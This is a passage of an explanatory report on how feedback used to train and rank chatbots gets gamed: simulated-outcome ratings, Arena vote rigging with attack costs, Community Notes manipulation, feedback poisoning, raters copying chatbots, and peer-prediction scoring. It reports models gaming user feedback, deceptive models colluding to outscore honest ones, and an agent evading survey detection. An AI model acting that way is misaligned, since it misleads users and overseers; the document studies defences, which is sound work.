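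No real people took part, and the researchers admit that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. The experiments show what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it does. Meta's goodbyes and Cursor's broken tool calls are far milder examples from live products. Paid comparisons have an advantage here because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses.

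### Asking after the outcome

Much of this gaming works because users judge an answer before they know its consequences. A shopper may be pleased to hear that a television has the right resolution, then discover when it arrives that it doesn't. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting the judgement after the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes can be expensive, and exposing people to harmful ones would be unethical, so the method simulates them. A language model predicts what the user would do after the conversation and what would follow, and the evaluator sees this prediction before rating the chatbot.

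The chatbot can influence what a user expects, but not the simulated outcome if the simulator works from the facts rather than the chatbot's claims. The chatbot therefore gains nothing by making a product sound better than it is. The simulator may still be wrong, in which case the chatbot will learn from false outcomes.

Liang and colleagues tested this on a shopping assistant. Each simulated customer had a requirement and chose among three products, whose features only the chatbot could see. A large language model played both the customer and the evaluator and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training. The researchers trained one chatbot on judgements made straight after the conversation and another on judgements made after the simulated outcome. Then 200 people each used one of the two chatbots to shop for a product that met an assigned requirement. They rated the chatbot on a scale from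 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the chatbot again and decided whether to keep the product.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

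The benefit was −1 for a product that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. By this measure, shoppers who used the first chatbot would have done better on average to buy nothing, yet before the outcome they rated it as highly as the second. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot.

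This is strong evidence for one simple kind of task, where a single hidden fact decides whether the user is satisfied. Liang and colleagues accept that more complicated situations, whose consequences unfold in stages, may need more than one simple simulation. The training judgements came from a language model, so the study doesn't show how well human evaluators would use simulated outcomes.

Real outcomes avoid the simulator's errors but take time. If Cursor waited a week to see whether an edit survived, it could have released more than 30 newer versions, and the feedback would be about a model that had already been replaced. The outcome may also have other causes, such as a programmer deleting good code because the project has changed. Jackson and colleagues expect some delay anyway, because users will respond less often as agents take on longer tasks, though they will then judge a finished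 piece of work.

### Choices for the designer

It is safest to train on one signal and check the result with another that is harder to game. A code assistant might learn from acceptances and edits, which are plentiful, while its developer releases a new version only if users in a small trial also keep its code in place for a few weeks. The developer should also record which suggestions users saw and ignored, and how long each was on screen, because a suggestion that vanished after half a second provides no evidence about quality.

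Questions interrupt people, so a designer can ask only a few. The best time to ask is once the user can tell whether the output worked, for example when the code has run or the trip is over. Software should choose among these moments at random, because a model that can influence the timing may learn to ask just after something has gone well, much as Composer learned to avoid the cases that counted against it.

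Developers can randomise what people see in two ways. Showing two outputs side by side, as in Copilot Arena, compares them for the same person and task, so differences in how readily people click matter less. But it doubles the reading and makes everyone wait for the slower model. Randomly assigning each user to one version works better for measuring survival and return visits, because these reflect weeks of use. In either case, the developer should record how likely each output was to appear. Copilot Arena deliberately showed fast pairs more often, so an average over all pairs has to correct for that.

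Users who never respond can distort feedback even when everyone who does respond is honest. Suppose 80% of 10,000 users are satisfied, 1% of the satisfied ones click thumbs-up, and 5% of the dissatisfied ones click thumbs-down. The developer receives 80 positive clicks and 100 negative ones, so only 44% are positive. Suppose a new version then ends its answers with a warm goodbye, which doubles the share of satisfied users who click. The positive share rises to 62%, although users are no more satisfied than before.

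To detect this, the developer can randomly sample outputs that received no response and either ask those users one short question or have a trusted evaluator judge the outputs. Some users will ignore the question too, but the evaluator's verdicts don't depend on which users respond. An average over all users would have hidden the therapy chatbot's harm, so the sample should include extra cases from groups that may be vulnerable.

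Consent limits how much a developer can learn about what users do with a model's output. To check whether code survives, the developer has to monitor someone's project for weeks, and an edited medical note contains facts about a patient who never used the product. Copilot Arena offers a partial solution. By default it stores users' code for research, but they can restrict this to debugging or turn it off. Even then, it can record votes, waiting times, file types and the lengths and positions of completions, which is enough to rank the models. Users can't stop the extension from sending the current file to its servers and to the companies that run the models, because it needs the file to produce a completion. Chi and colleagues tell users this before they choose, and advise anyone with sensitive code to opt out of data collection. Code from banks or hospitals may therefore be scarce in the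 stored data, so a model trained on it would learn little from settings where mistakes could be especially harmful.

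## Protecting open feedback from organised groups

The designer of a public voting site can't punish careless or dishonest raters by withholding pay, because they are unpaid. A rater whose account is suspended can often open another for little or nothing. An organised group also gets its reward outside the site. A company gains publicity when its chatbot ranks higher, and some people bet on which model will lead.

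If a group values the result at V, and changing it takes N fake votes at a cost of c each, the attack is worthwhile whenever V > N × c. The designer cannot control V, so every defence works by raising N or c.

### From blind votes to a ranking

The best-studied case is Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two randomly chosen models, and votes for the better one. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the ranking, and people may vote as often as they like. The ranking has become valuable. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the company was valued at $3.1 billion after raising $200 million in October 2026.

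Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which reward models also use. Each AI model gets one score, and the scores are set to best fit all the votes. On Arena's scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win 64% of their contests, and one 10 points ahead should win 51.4%. When several models are within a few points of each other, a small number of votes can change their order.

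Fake votes shift the scores of new models the most. Arena lists a model once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes. Suppose a new model wins half its contests against equally strong opponents. Adding 100 fake wins would raise its score by about 32 points after 1,000 votes, but by less than one point after 50,000.

Close rankings are fragile even without an attack. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes an analysis by researchers at MIT and IBM in which removing 0.003% of the ratings changed the top model. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) finds similar weakness in rankings for images, web design and search. These tests remove the most influential votes, and losing the same number at random would usually change nothing. But the results do show that first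 place can be close to a tie. Arena now shows the best and worst rank each model could plausibly have, which helps readers who look past first place.

### How many fake votes it takes

Blind voting protects the ranking only if voters can't tell which model wrote which answer. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested 22 models and found that simple software could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. They then simulated an attack on a copy of the leaderboard built from about 1.7 million real votes. Moving one of the top five models by one place took between 163 and 3,125 fake votes, usually fewer than 1,000. Lifting the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Models at the bottom had fewer votes, and one rose four places with 381 fake votes.

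These figures count only the votes in which the favoured model appeared. With 129 models in the simulation, a given model appeared in about one pair in 65. Raising the second-placed model to first took 696 votes, but the attacker had to go through about 45,000 pairs to cast them.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that an attacker can also raise a model's rank by voting on pairs that don't include it. The software fits all the scores together, so a vote against a rival can help the favoured model. Using about 1.7 million past votes, Min and colleagues found that hundreds of fake votes could be enough to improve a model's rank. With 20,000 fake votes, a model rose about ten places on average if the attacker used every pair, and four if they used only the pairs that included it. Adding up to 100,000 honest votes from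 other people reduced the gain by only about one place.

Those results are for an attacker who knows every model's identity. In a more realistic test with 25 models, where the attacker had to use software to guess the identities, the average gain was three to five places. Neither group altered the live ranking, and the site's operators told Huang and colleagues that they knew of no real attempt to manipulate it.

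### Working out the price of an attack

Huang and colleagues add up an attacker's costs as

(accounts × price per account) + (actions × price per action) + cost of recognising the model.

Without defences, an attacker needs only one account, and each action (a prompt or a vote) costs almost nothing. The only significant expense is the recognition software, which Huang and colleagues put at $440.

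If the site ignores votes on reused prompts, the attacker needs a new prompt for each pair and has to teach the software to recognise the model's answer to it. Huang and colleagues estimate that this costs $2.20 per prompt. The table applies their figures to the 45,000 pairs needed to move the second-placed model to first. It also shows a limit of 100 pairs per account, with a price of $3 per account assumed for this example.

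| Defence | Calculation | Cost of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | Recognition software only | $440 |
| 100 pairs per account | $440 + 450 accounts × $3 | $1,790 |
| Every prompt must be new | 45,000 × $2.20 | $99,000 |
| Both | $99,000 + 450 accounts × $3 | $100,350 |

The $99,000 estimate of an attacker's cost is probably too high. Min and colleagues found that their recognition software still worked on prompts it had never seen, so an attacker might not need to retrain it each time. A model's owner can identify its own model's answers more easily, by keeping a record of them or hiding a mark in them. Even at $99,000, the defence would discourage a hobbyist more than a company whose next funding round depends on its model's rank.

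**Random assignment** multiplies the number of actions an attack needs. If attackers could choose which models they saw, they would need only 696 pairs instead of 45,000. At $2.20 per pair, the attack would cost $1,531. Random pairing protected the labelling games in much the same way. Random assignment protects less well against attackers who also vote on the other pairs.

**Hiding models' identities** means attackers have to work out which model wrote each answer, and some of their votes are wasted when they can't. In Min and colleagues' simulations, an attacker who couldn't identify the models in half the pairs gained between four and six places, down from nine or ten. Arena already discards votes when an answer reveals the model's name, but it can't easily hide a model's writing style.

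**Accounts and rate limits** make every batch of votes harder to cast. Honest users usually have an email address or phone number already, so logging in takes them little effort, though people may ask different questions once they are no longer anonymous. The rate limit also has to be high enough for honest users who vote often.

**Anomaly detection** forces attackers to use some votes to look like ordinary users. Huang and colleagues compared each voter's choices with those expected from ordinary users. This caught attackers who voted at random on pairs without their favoured model, but not those who followed the public ranking on these pairs. The researchers' solution was to publish a slightly altered ranking, so that anyone copying it would also copy its errors. Larger alterations catch more attackers but make the ranking less accurate for honest readers.

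Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that went against a strong favourite. In their strictest version, the attacker still gained six or seven places. The filter also damages honest data. If one model really beats another 72% of the time and the site discards every vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, the stronger model will appear never to lose to the weaker one.

**Weighting voters by their record** delays an attacker. Suppose an account's votes count only once it has cast 50 that look reasonable. The 450 accounts in the table would first have to supply 22,500 useful votes, which would take 125 hours at 20 seconds each. Deciding what looks reasonable is difficult, though gold questions with undisputed answers are a fairer test than agreement with the majority. A patient attacker can also build a good record and then vote dishonestly.

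No combination of these defences stops an attacker who hires large numbers of real people to vote, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

### When every vote is honest

Voters on Arena also choose the questions, which paid annotators usually don't. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, show that this alone makes the rankings open to manipulation. Using about 100,000 Arena votes, they added comparisons in whichever language suited a chosen model best. One model rose from 33rd to 18th after they added comparisons in Hungarian. Each added vote matched an honest preference, so a check for dishonest voting would not detect them. Site operators can instead sort prompts into groups and give each group a fixed weight, but an attacker may find a category the operators haven't thought of.

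Developers can also influence a ranking by entering extra models. A new entrant that loses to the favoured model but beats that model's rivals makes the rivals look weaker. Adding ten copies of a suitable model moved one competitor from 19th to 4th, although most gains were between one and seven places. Fleisig and colleagues tested a formula that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. It cut the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81.

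In these simulations, a gain of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 fake votes, or 2% of the total. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number needed grows roughly in proportion to the leaderboard's size. On Arena's main text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes, 2% would be 100,000. Arena's code and search rankings are closer in size to the one they tested, so they are easier to manipulate.

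### What Arena has changed

The site had some defences before these studies, including bot detection, rate limits and checks for malicious users. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran it, published its method for identifying anomalous users, which let outsiders audit it but also let attackers study it. After Huang and colleagues reported their attack in August 2024, the operators worked with them on further protection, including logins and reCAPTCHA.

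Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, commits it to showing publicly available models with roughly equal probability, apart from adjustments to protect the ranking and to collect votes on new or leading models. The policy doesn't explain how Arena screens voters, so outsiders can't easily judge how much an attack would cost today.

Arena has also begun to collect votes from people who came to do something else. Since March 2026 it has turned 10% of its one-to-one chats into blind comparisons, and these votes began to count in May, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. An attacker would have to start about ten chats to get one such comparison, though the ordinary voting page is still open to them. In the new votes, people favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier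 replies. Arena estimates both biases and removes them from the scores.

In June it added a ranking of AI agents based partly on what users do, such as downloading a file or asking the agent to try again. Faking a whole working session takes more effort than faking a click, but a group with its own software agents could do it.

### Requiring support from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, on the social network X, uses a different rule. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note publicly only if it has support from people who usually disagree with one another. This is called a bridging rule. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the formula, which predicts each rating as

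average rating + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant).

A rating counts as 1, 0.5 or 0. The software infers each rater's viewpoint from their past ratings, not from any stated politics, and places it on a single line that in practice mostly follows political orientation. It then finds the values that best fit all the ratings, and a note normally needs a score above 0.40 to appear.

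Suppose 90 raters on one side call a note helpful and 10 on the other call it unhelpful. The note has 90% approval, but the formula fits a straight line from 1 for the first group to 0 for the second, and scores the note by the line's height in the middle, which is 0.5. A second note that 70% of each group call helpful has a flat line at 0.7, so it scores higher despite its lower approval. (The full formula also subtracts the average rating and the raters' generosity, and pulls every value towards zero when there are few ratings.) Another thousand votes from the first side would not raise the first note's score, whereas on Arena they would count in full.

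An attacker therefore needs accounts that seem to disagree. Selvam and colleagues found in simulations that accounts could appear to disagree if they chose their earlier ratings carefully. Up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores could then pass the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings, assuming the accounts were spread across the full range of viewpoints found among real users. The figure was 7.0% with only the range that the simulated accounts actually reached. No note that the system had already scored as unhelpful could pass with so few extra ratings.

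They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score, so a voter who honestly dislikes the note can end up helping it. This can happen when nearly all the raters are on one side. A low rating from someone further out on that side then tilts the fitted line and raises it in the middle.

Selvam and colleagues put the cost of ten accounts and ten ratings at $30.50, almost all of it for phone plans to verify the accounts. They then consider counting only ratings from a random 1% of users. An attacker would need about 100 accounts for each one selected, which raises the cost to about $3,000. X has adopted a version of this defence. Anyone can still rate any note, but X recalculates the score using only the ratings it requested, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much.

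X also looks for accounts that often vote together, and recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. These safeguards make it harder to spread the $30.50 over many notes by reusing the same accounts. The simulations covered only the central formula, so they don't show how often an attack would succeed against the whole system. Four of the study's researchers work on Community Notes, so they know its defences well but also have an interest in how the results look.

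### Notes that never appear

Under bridging, most notes stay hidden. Of the 1.85 million notes in the data, which runs to January 2025, 7.9% had the status "helpful", 4.0% were "not helpful", and the other 88.1% still needed more ratings. Many of those may be poor notes that should stay hidden, but a correct note on a divisive subject can also stay hidden because one side won't support it. Raising the threshold would make manipulation harder but hide even more notes.

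In chatbot feedback, a bridging rule suits questions where the answer should be acceptable to people with different views, such as how to summarise a political dispute. It works poorly where people want different things. For example, training a model only on what everyone can accept does not help a user who likes short answers.

Community Notes ratings can also train AI systems. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI models write notes alongside people and learn from the ratings, while people still decide which notes appear. A model can't earn a high bridging score by pleasing only one side, which makes the score a better reward than a count of likes. But the model could still learn to write notes that sound balanced whether or not they are right. AI can also write notes much faster than people can rate them, and most notes already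 get too few ratings.

### Feedback buttons that train a model

A fake vote on a leaderboard misleads the people who read it, but a fake thumbs-up or thumbs-down can change the answers other users get if the developer trains the chatbot on those clicks. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single user could do this just by writing prompts and voting on the answers. After training on the votes, the model was more likely to repeat false facts or write insecure code for other people. The experiments used research models, so they don't show how well a commercial product would resist the attack.

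Positive clicks are rare, so each one has more weight. At the rate Meta saw, a million messages receive about 1,000 hearts. If one account gave 100 of them and 900 other people gave one each, that account would supply 10% of the positive examples.

The most direct defence is to limit how much any one account can contribute. If the developer counts at most two hearts per account, this attacker's share falls to 0.2%. The attacker could get back to 10% with 50 accounts, which would cost only $150 at $3 each, so a cap does little unless accounts are also hard to obtain. A cap has very little effect on honest users. In Copilot Arena, for example, a cap of 20 votes would have left most programmers unaffected.

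A cap across the whole dataset can still miss a narrow attack, because an obscure question may have only two hearts as feedback. The developer can therefore require support from several unconnected accounts before feedback on a subject affects training, much as reCAPTCHA waited for several random visitors to agree on a word. It also helps to hold new feedback for a while before using it. A leaderboard can delete fake votes and recalculate its scores within minutes, but a developer who discovers them after training may have to train the model again.

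## Handling raters who use AI, and AI models as raters

Instead of guessing or judging by length, a rater who wants to save effort can now paste both answers into a chatbot and report its choice, or let an AI agent (here, a program that operates a web browser by itself) do the whole task. The vote looks careful and may well be right, but it isn't the human judgement the designer paid for.

### How often people hand the task to AI

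In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) put 12 detection tests into one survey and kept the five that caught AI agents but flagged few people. One of the five measured typing rhythm, and another hid an instruction in transparent text that only software would read. Of 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. Online, the share ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with five other platforms between 8% and 20%. The online samples were small (76 to 205 respondents per platform), and some who failed may have been people who looked up answers or pasted text.

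A study funded by Prolific found far less AI use. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Sean Westwood, a political scientist who has warned about AI in surveys, objected that nobody outside Prolific can check its detector. Both studies found that Mechanical Turk did far worse than the other sources.

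Those figures mostly concern agents that take the whole survey. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue for separating these agents from people who ask a chatbot for help, because an agent must also maintain a credible account on the platform. (Two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific.) Chatbot help seems much more common, at least when the task involves writing. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, tracked one open-ended question in a pilot on Prolific and found that 45% of participants tried to copy or paste. They also cite a study in which up to 24% of crowd workers used a language model after being asked not to.

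Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

The evidence about people paid to train chatbots consists of individual cases. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several of OpenAI's contractors had lost their work for using AI to do it. The rules for such projects ban ChatGPT and even Grammarly, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). None of this evidence shows how often annotators click on the answer a chatbot chose. Those clicks would also be harder to detect than AI-written text, because a click has no writing style.

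### Why the older defences fail

*How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed attention checks to catch people who weren't reading. Language models read everything, and an agent that Westwood built in 2025 passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. In the Prolific study, chatbots that took the survey outperformed people on nearly all measures of data quality. A designer who keeps only the responses that look best may therefore be selecting for AI.

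Scoring raters against each other can reward copying. Suppose two raters both report the verdicts of one chatbot. The chatbot's answers occasionally change between runs, so the raters agree on 95% of the pairs they share. The software assigns the labels A and B at random, so their verdicts on different pairs match 50% of the time. Multi-task scoring subtracts the second figure from the first and gives each of them 0.45 points, while two careful readers get 0.18 each.

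Raters who all picked the longer answer also outscored careful readers, but a rater who did so alone, with a careful partner, scored only 0.06. A rater who copies a good chatbot can score well even when no one else copies it. If the chatbot is right 85% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to people's, a lone copier agrees with a careful partner 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 71% of the time and scores 0.21. Careful reading is then no longer an equilibrium, however much each point is worth.

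Gold questions fail for a similar reason. A careful reader who is right 80% of the time has a 91% chance of getting at least 14 of 20 right, and someone who copies this chatbot has a 98% chance. The term p(careful) − p(lazy) in the effort condition is therefore negative, so no bonus for passing can make careful reading worthwhile.

Copying a chatbot's answers does the most harm when the designer wants to know what people prefer. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, the chatbot always picks A, and 30% of raters copy it. The recorded share for A is then 0.7 × 60% + 30% = 72%, and under the Bradley–Terry model the reward model learns a gap between the two answers more than twice as large as the real one. Gold questions can't reveal this, because they use pairs with an undisputed winner, and the chatbot picks that winner too.

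### Paying only for what the chatbot didn't supply

Grouping the pairs by which answer is longer removes the reward for choosing answers by length. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to a chatbot's opinion. The designer has a chatbot judge the pairs, groups them by its verdict and calculates chance agreement within each group. A rater who copies the chatbot then scores close to zero.

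The table applies this to the running example under two assumptions. The designer uses the same chatbot as the copiers, and each run departs at random from the chatbot's usual verdict, just often enough that two runs agree 95% of the time.

| Raters | Ordinary multi-task score | Score after sorting by the chatbot's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both read carefully | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| One copies, the other reads | 0.21 | 0.02 |
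| Both copy | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Careful readers' scores fall by half, because the chatbot could have predicted much of what they agree on, but they are now the highest. A rater with a careful partner does better by reading than by copying if a point is worth more than about $5.65. When both raters copy, they score less than before, but this is still an equilibrium because a rater whose partner copies would get 0.02 by reading instead of 0.05 by copying.

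Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested their assumptions on 3,459 social media comments that people had labelled for toxicity and 10,461 pairs of model answers that people had compared. Five language models stood in for the copiers' chatbots. The strictest assumption, that sorting removes everything copiers have in common, failed. The results supported a weaker assumption, that after sorting, two people's judgements have more in common than a model's and a person's do. But this was reliable only when the designer sorted by the same model the copier had used, so a rater who uses an unusual chatbot keeps part of the advantage.

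They also replaced some workers in the data with simulated cheaters. Up to a fifth of workers copied GPT-4, up to a fifth answered at random, and up to a fifth nearly always gave the most common label. On the answer pairs, a genuine worker outscored a cheater 85% of the time on average under the new score, compared with 70% under ordinary multi-task scoring. The advantage was larger when the mixture of cheaters was unfavourable. In the worst tenth of trials, the ordinary score ranked the genuine worker higher 43% of the time or less, which is worse than chance, while the new score stayed near 77%. On the toxicity labels the gain was small (91% against 89%). Having a model judge half of the items was usually enough to improve on the ordinary score.

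A simpler rule, which counts agreement only when both raters contradict the chatbot, averaged 70% on the answer pairs. It gives honest raters no credit when they agree with the chatbot, and it gives other raters a reason to contradict the chatbot on purpose.

The evidence supports using the method against lazy copying. Its better-supported guarantee covers people who judge some pairs and copy or guess on the rest. It doesn't cover someone who reads both answers, looks at the chatbot's verdict and then combines that verdict with their own judgment. Careful readers also score lower as chatbots improve. If the chatbot in the example were right 95% of the time, two careful readers would score only 0.03 after sorting, and each point would have to be worth much more to cover their time.

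### Watching the rater, or asking what only the rater knows

Supervised sessions do not rely on statistics to detect AI use. Rilla and colleagues suggest live video calls in which participants answer aloud. They consider this the strongest form of verification, though it takes far more staff time and raises privacy concerns. If a supervisor earns as much as a rater and watches one person, the labour cost of a comparison rises from $0.40 to $0.80. Watching ten people at once adds only $0.04 per comparison, but the supervisor is then more likely to miss someone using a phone under the desk.

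Designers can also use a small supervised group to estimate how many votes in a large remote group are copied from a chatbot. Suppose supervised raters agree with a popular chatbot on 70% of pairs, similar raters working at home agree with it on 85%, and copied verdicts match it 95% of the time. About 60% of the remote votes could then be copies, since 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 95% = 85%. This estimate doesn't require accusing any particular rater, which is an advantage because Velutharambath and colleagues found that researchers often reject work or block workers on unreliable evidence.

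Simpler obstacles help with casual use of AI. An earlier version of *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla and colleagues, 2025) reports that after the researchers added several, only 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, and 1.6% (16 people) repeated a word hidden in white text. Only two of those 16 scored low on the current, invisible version of reCAPTCHA, so that test alone would have missed most of them.

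Typing rhythm was the best single test in the study by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, but it can't be used on a rater who only clicks on an answer. Asking raters to type a sentence of explanation would provide some evidence, although they could still retype what a chatbot wrote. The tests also have to stay secret and change often. All six specially built agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey failed the tests, but one whose designer knew every test was never caught.

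That last agent took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run, for a survey that paid $1. Running costs therefore protect cheap surveys, but they do little to protect expert annotation, since a lawyer at $125 an hour earns about $47 in that time.

The designer can also ask about something the chatbot has no access to. A rater who brings a question from their own work, uses the answer and reports a day later whether it helped knows something that a model can't learn from the text. Implicit feedback already has this advantage. A chatbot can still invent a plausible experience, and the designer can't check the report against other raters' answers because no other rater shares the real experience. The designer therefore needs outside evidence, such as the finished document or the receipt. These tasks also suit only some questions. They show whether advice on fixing a tap worked, but not which of two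 poems is better.

### Scoring written reasons

If raters explain their choices, the designer has more to score than a single click. Two people rarely use the same words, however, so counting matches doesn't work. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, go back to the peer-prediction method of Miller and colleagues, which scores one rater's report as a forecast of another's. A language model now supplies the probabilities that the designer used to need, because it can assign a probability to each successive word. The first reviewer's score is

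ln P(second review | first review),

where the model sees the first review and estimates the probability of the second. In another version the model also sees a summary of the item, so the first reviewer earns nothing extra for repeating it:

ln P(second review | first review, summary).

Suppose two people review a scientific paper, and the second complains about a gap in a proof. From the abstract alone, the model assigns that complaint a probability of 1%. If the first review also doubts the proof, the probability might rise to 20%, which adds ln 20 (about 3.0) points. A first review that calls the paper "a valuable contribution" leaves the probability at 1% and adds nothing. Reviewers also write in similar styles, so another language model first rewrites both reviews as plain lists of judgements.

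Lu and colleagues proved that making an effort and reporting honestly is an approximate equilibrium if the model's probabilities are accurate enough. They tested the scores on reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference, before chatbots could have produced them. In 500 pairs, they replaced one human review with a chatbot's review of the same paper. Without the abstract, the average score fell by 10.0 points for GPT-3.5 and 2.9 for GPT-4. With the abstract, it fell by 9.2 and 5.4, and the differences varied less from pair to pair. The abstract therefore made GPT-4's reviews easier to tell from human ones.

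Single scores are still very noisy. With the abstract, the drop for GPT-4 had a standard deviation of 14.7 points. The differences were roughly normally distributed, so the human review would score higher only about 64% of the time. If scores were averaged over 20 reviews, the person would score higher about 95% of the time, so the scores are better suited to a monthly bonus than to payment for each review.

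The experiment also didn't change the partner's review. If both reviewers pasted text from the same chatbot, each review would probably make the other very easy to predict, and the pair might outscore two people who had read the paper. Lu and colleagues didn't study such strategies. They also used chatbots from 2023. A current model would write a much better review, so the gap they measured may have closed.

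### Using weak models to check strong ones

Peer prediction can also score AI models. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, ICLR 2026) addresses the case where a model answers questions that its evaluators can't answer themselves. Asking a weaker model to judge the answers is risky because the stronger one may be able to mislead it.

Their method gives several models the same question and has another model, the scorer, read the answers. To score Ann's answer, the scorer estimates how probable Ben's answer is before and after reading Ann's (both of them are models here). Ann's score is

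ln P(Ben's answer | Ann's answer) − ln P(Ben's answer),

added up over all the other models and all the scorers. If Ann's working raises the probability of Ben's answer from 2% to 6%, she gains ln 3, or 1.1 points. If it misleads the scorer and the probability falls to 1%, she loses 0.7. The scorer never has to decide who is right. It only predicts text, and the designer needs no answer key.

Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions from 85 fields and used the correct answers only to check the results. In one experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high mutual-predictability scores over answers with low ones. The second round of training restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, although the model that computed the scores had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of an AI judge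 restored less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

Mutual-predictability scores worked best when the scorer was much smaller than the model under test, including when it was more than 100 times smaller. An AI judge's ratings, by contrast, were worse than chance at separating honest answers from deceptive ones when the model under test was 5 to 20 times larger than the judge. Qiu and colleagues explain that a capable scorer can work out much of the answer alone, so another model's answer changes its prediction very little. A weak scorer depends on the other model's answer, so an honest answer improves its prediction more and a deceptive one worsens it more.

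The pattern has exceptions. With a 0.36-billion-parameter scorer, the honest versions of 7-billion-parameter models outscored their deceptive versions on 72% to 79% of questions, depending on the model. With one 3-billion-parameter scorer, the figure for one of those models was only 44%. Designers should therefore test several scorers on questions with known answers, as Qiu and colleagues advise.

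The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across topics in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities, and −0.56 in general knowledge, where models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. This is discouraging for chatbot feedback, because many of the questions concern tone or taste and can't be answered by a chain of reasoning.

### When the models share a mistake or coordinate

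Qiu and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium, and the one with the highest payoff, if all the models and scorers start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Real models don't start with the same beliefs, so they also proved an approximate version for large groups whose beliefs vary but come from the same population. In both proofs, honesty means reporting what the model believes. If every model has learned the same falsehood from similar training data, their answers predict one another well, and they get high scores for repeating it.

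Coordination is a more direct threat, but the proofs consider only a model that deceives alone. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter scorer, honest answers scored higher when one of the four was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. A 0.36-billion-parameter scorer did better. Even with three deceptive models, a model could on average raise its own score by switching to honesty. The deceptive models had been told to deceive but had not been trained to cooperate. Qiu and colleagues found similar results with a model that had become misleading through ordinary training on human feedback, and with models from different companies, which makes it less likely that the scores simply reward similar writing.

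Longer training could still lead models to coordinate without an agreement between them. If two models ended their answers with the same odd phrase, each answer would make the other easier to predict, and both would earn points for something unrelated to the question. The training experiment used a fixed set of scored answers, so the models had no chance to discover such tricks. A designer who keeps training on these scores can make the tricks harder for models to discover by mixing models from different developers, rewriting the answers in a standard form before scoring, and having people check a random sample.

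## A worked design, from budget to trial run

No single defence stops every kind of gaming, so a designer has to combine several and decide how much to spend on each. The writing assistant in this section is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented unless a source is named. As in the running example, careful reading costs $0.40 and is right 80% of the time.

The assistant drafts emails on request. For some requests it shows the user two drafts, and the software records which one they use. A paid panel compares a sample of these pairs, and professional editors check part of the panel's work.

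### The judgement wanted and the ways to fake it

The designer first writes the judgement as a single question: "Which draft would this person rather send, with as little editing as possible?" Asking which draft is "better written" would reward polish that the sender has to remove.

The next step is to list the easiest ways to fake an answer. A user in a hurry can take whichever draft comes first. A panel member can click at random, always pick the same side, pick the longer draft or paste both drafts into a chatbot. An organised group can open accounts and use only the drafts that mention its product.

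### What users see and what the software records

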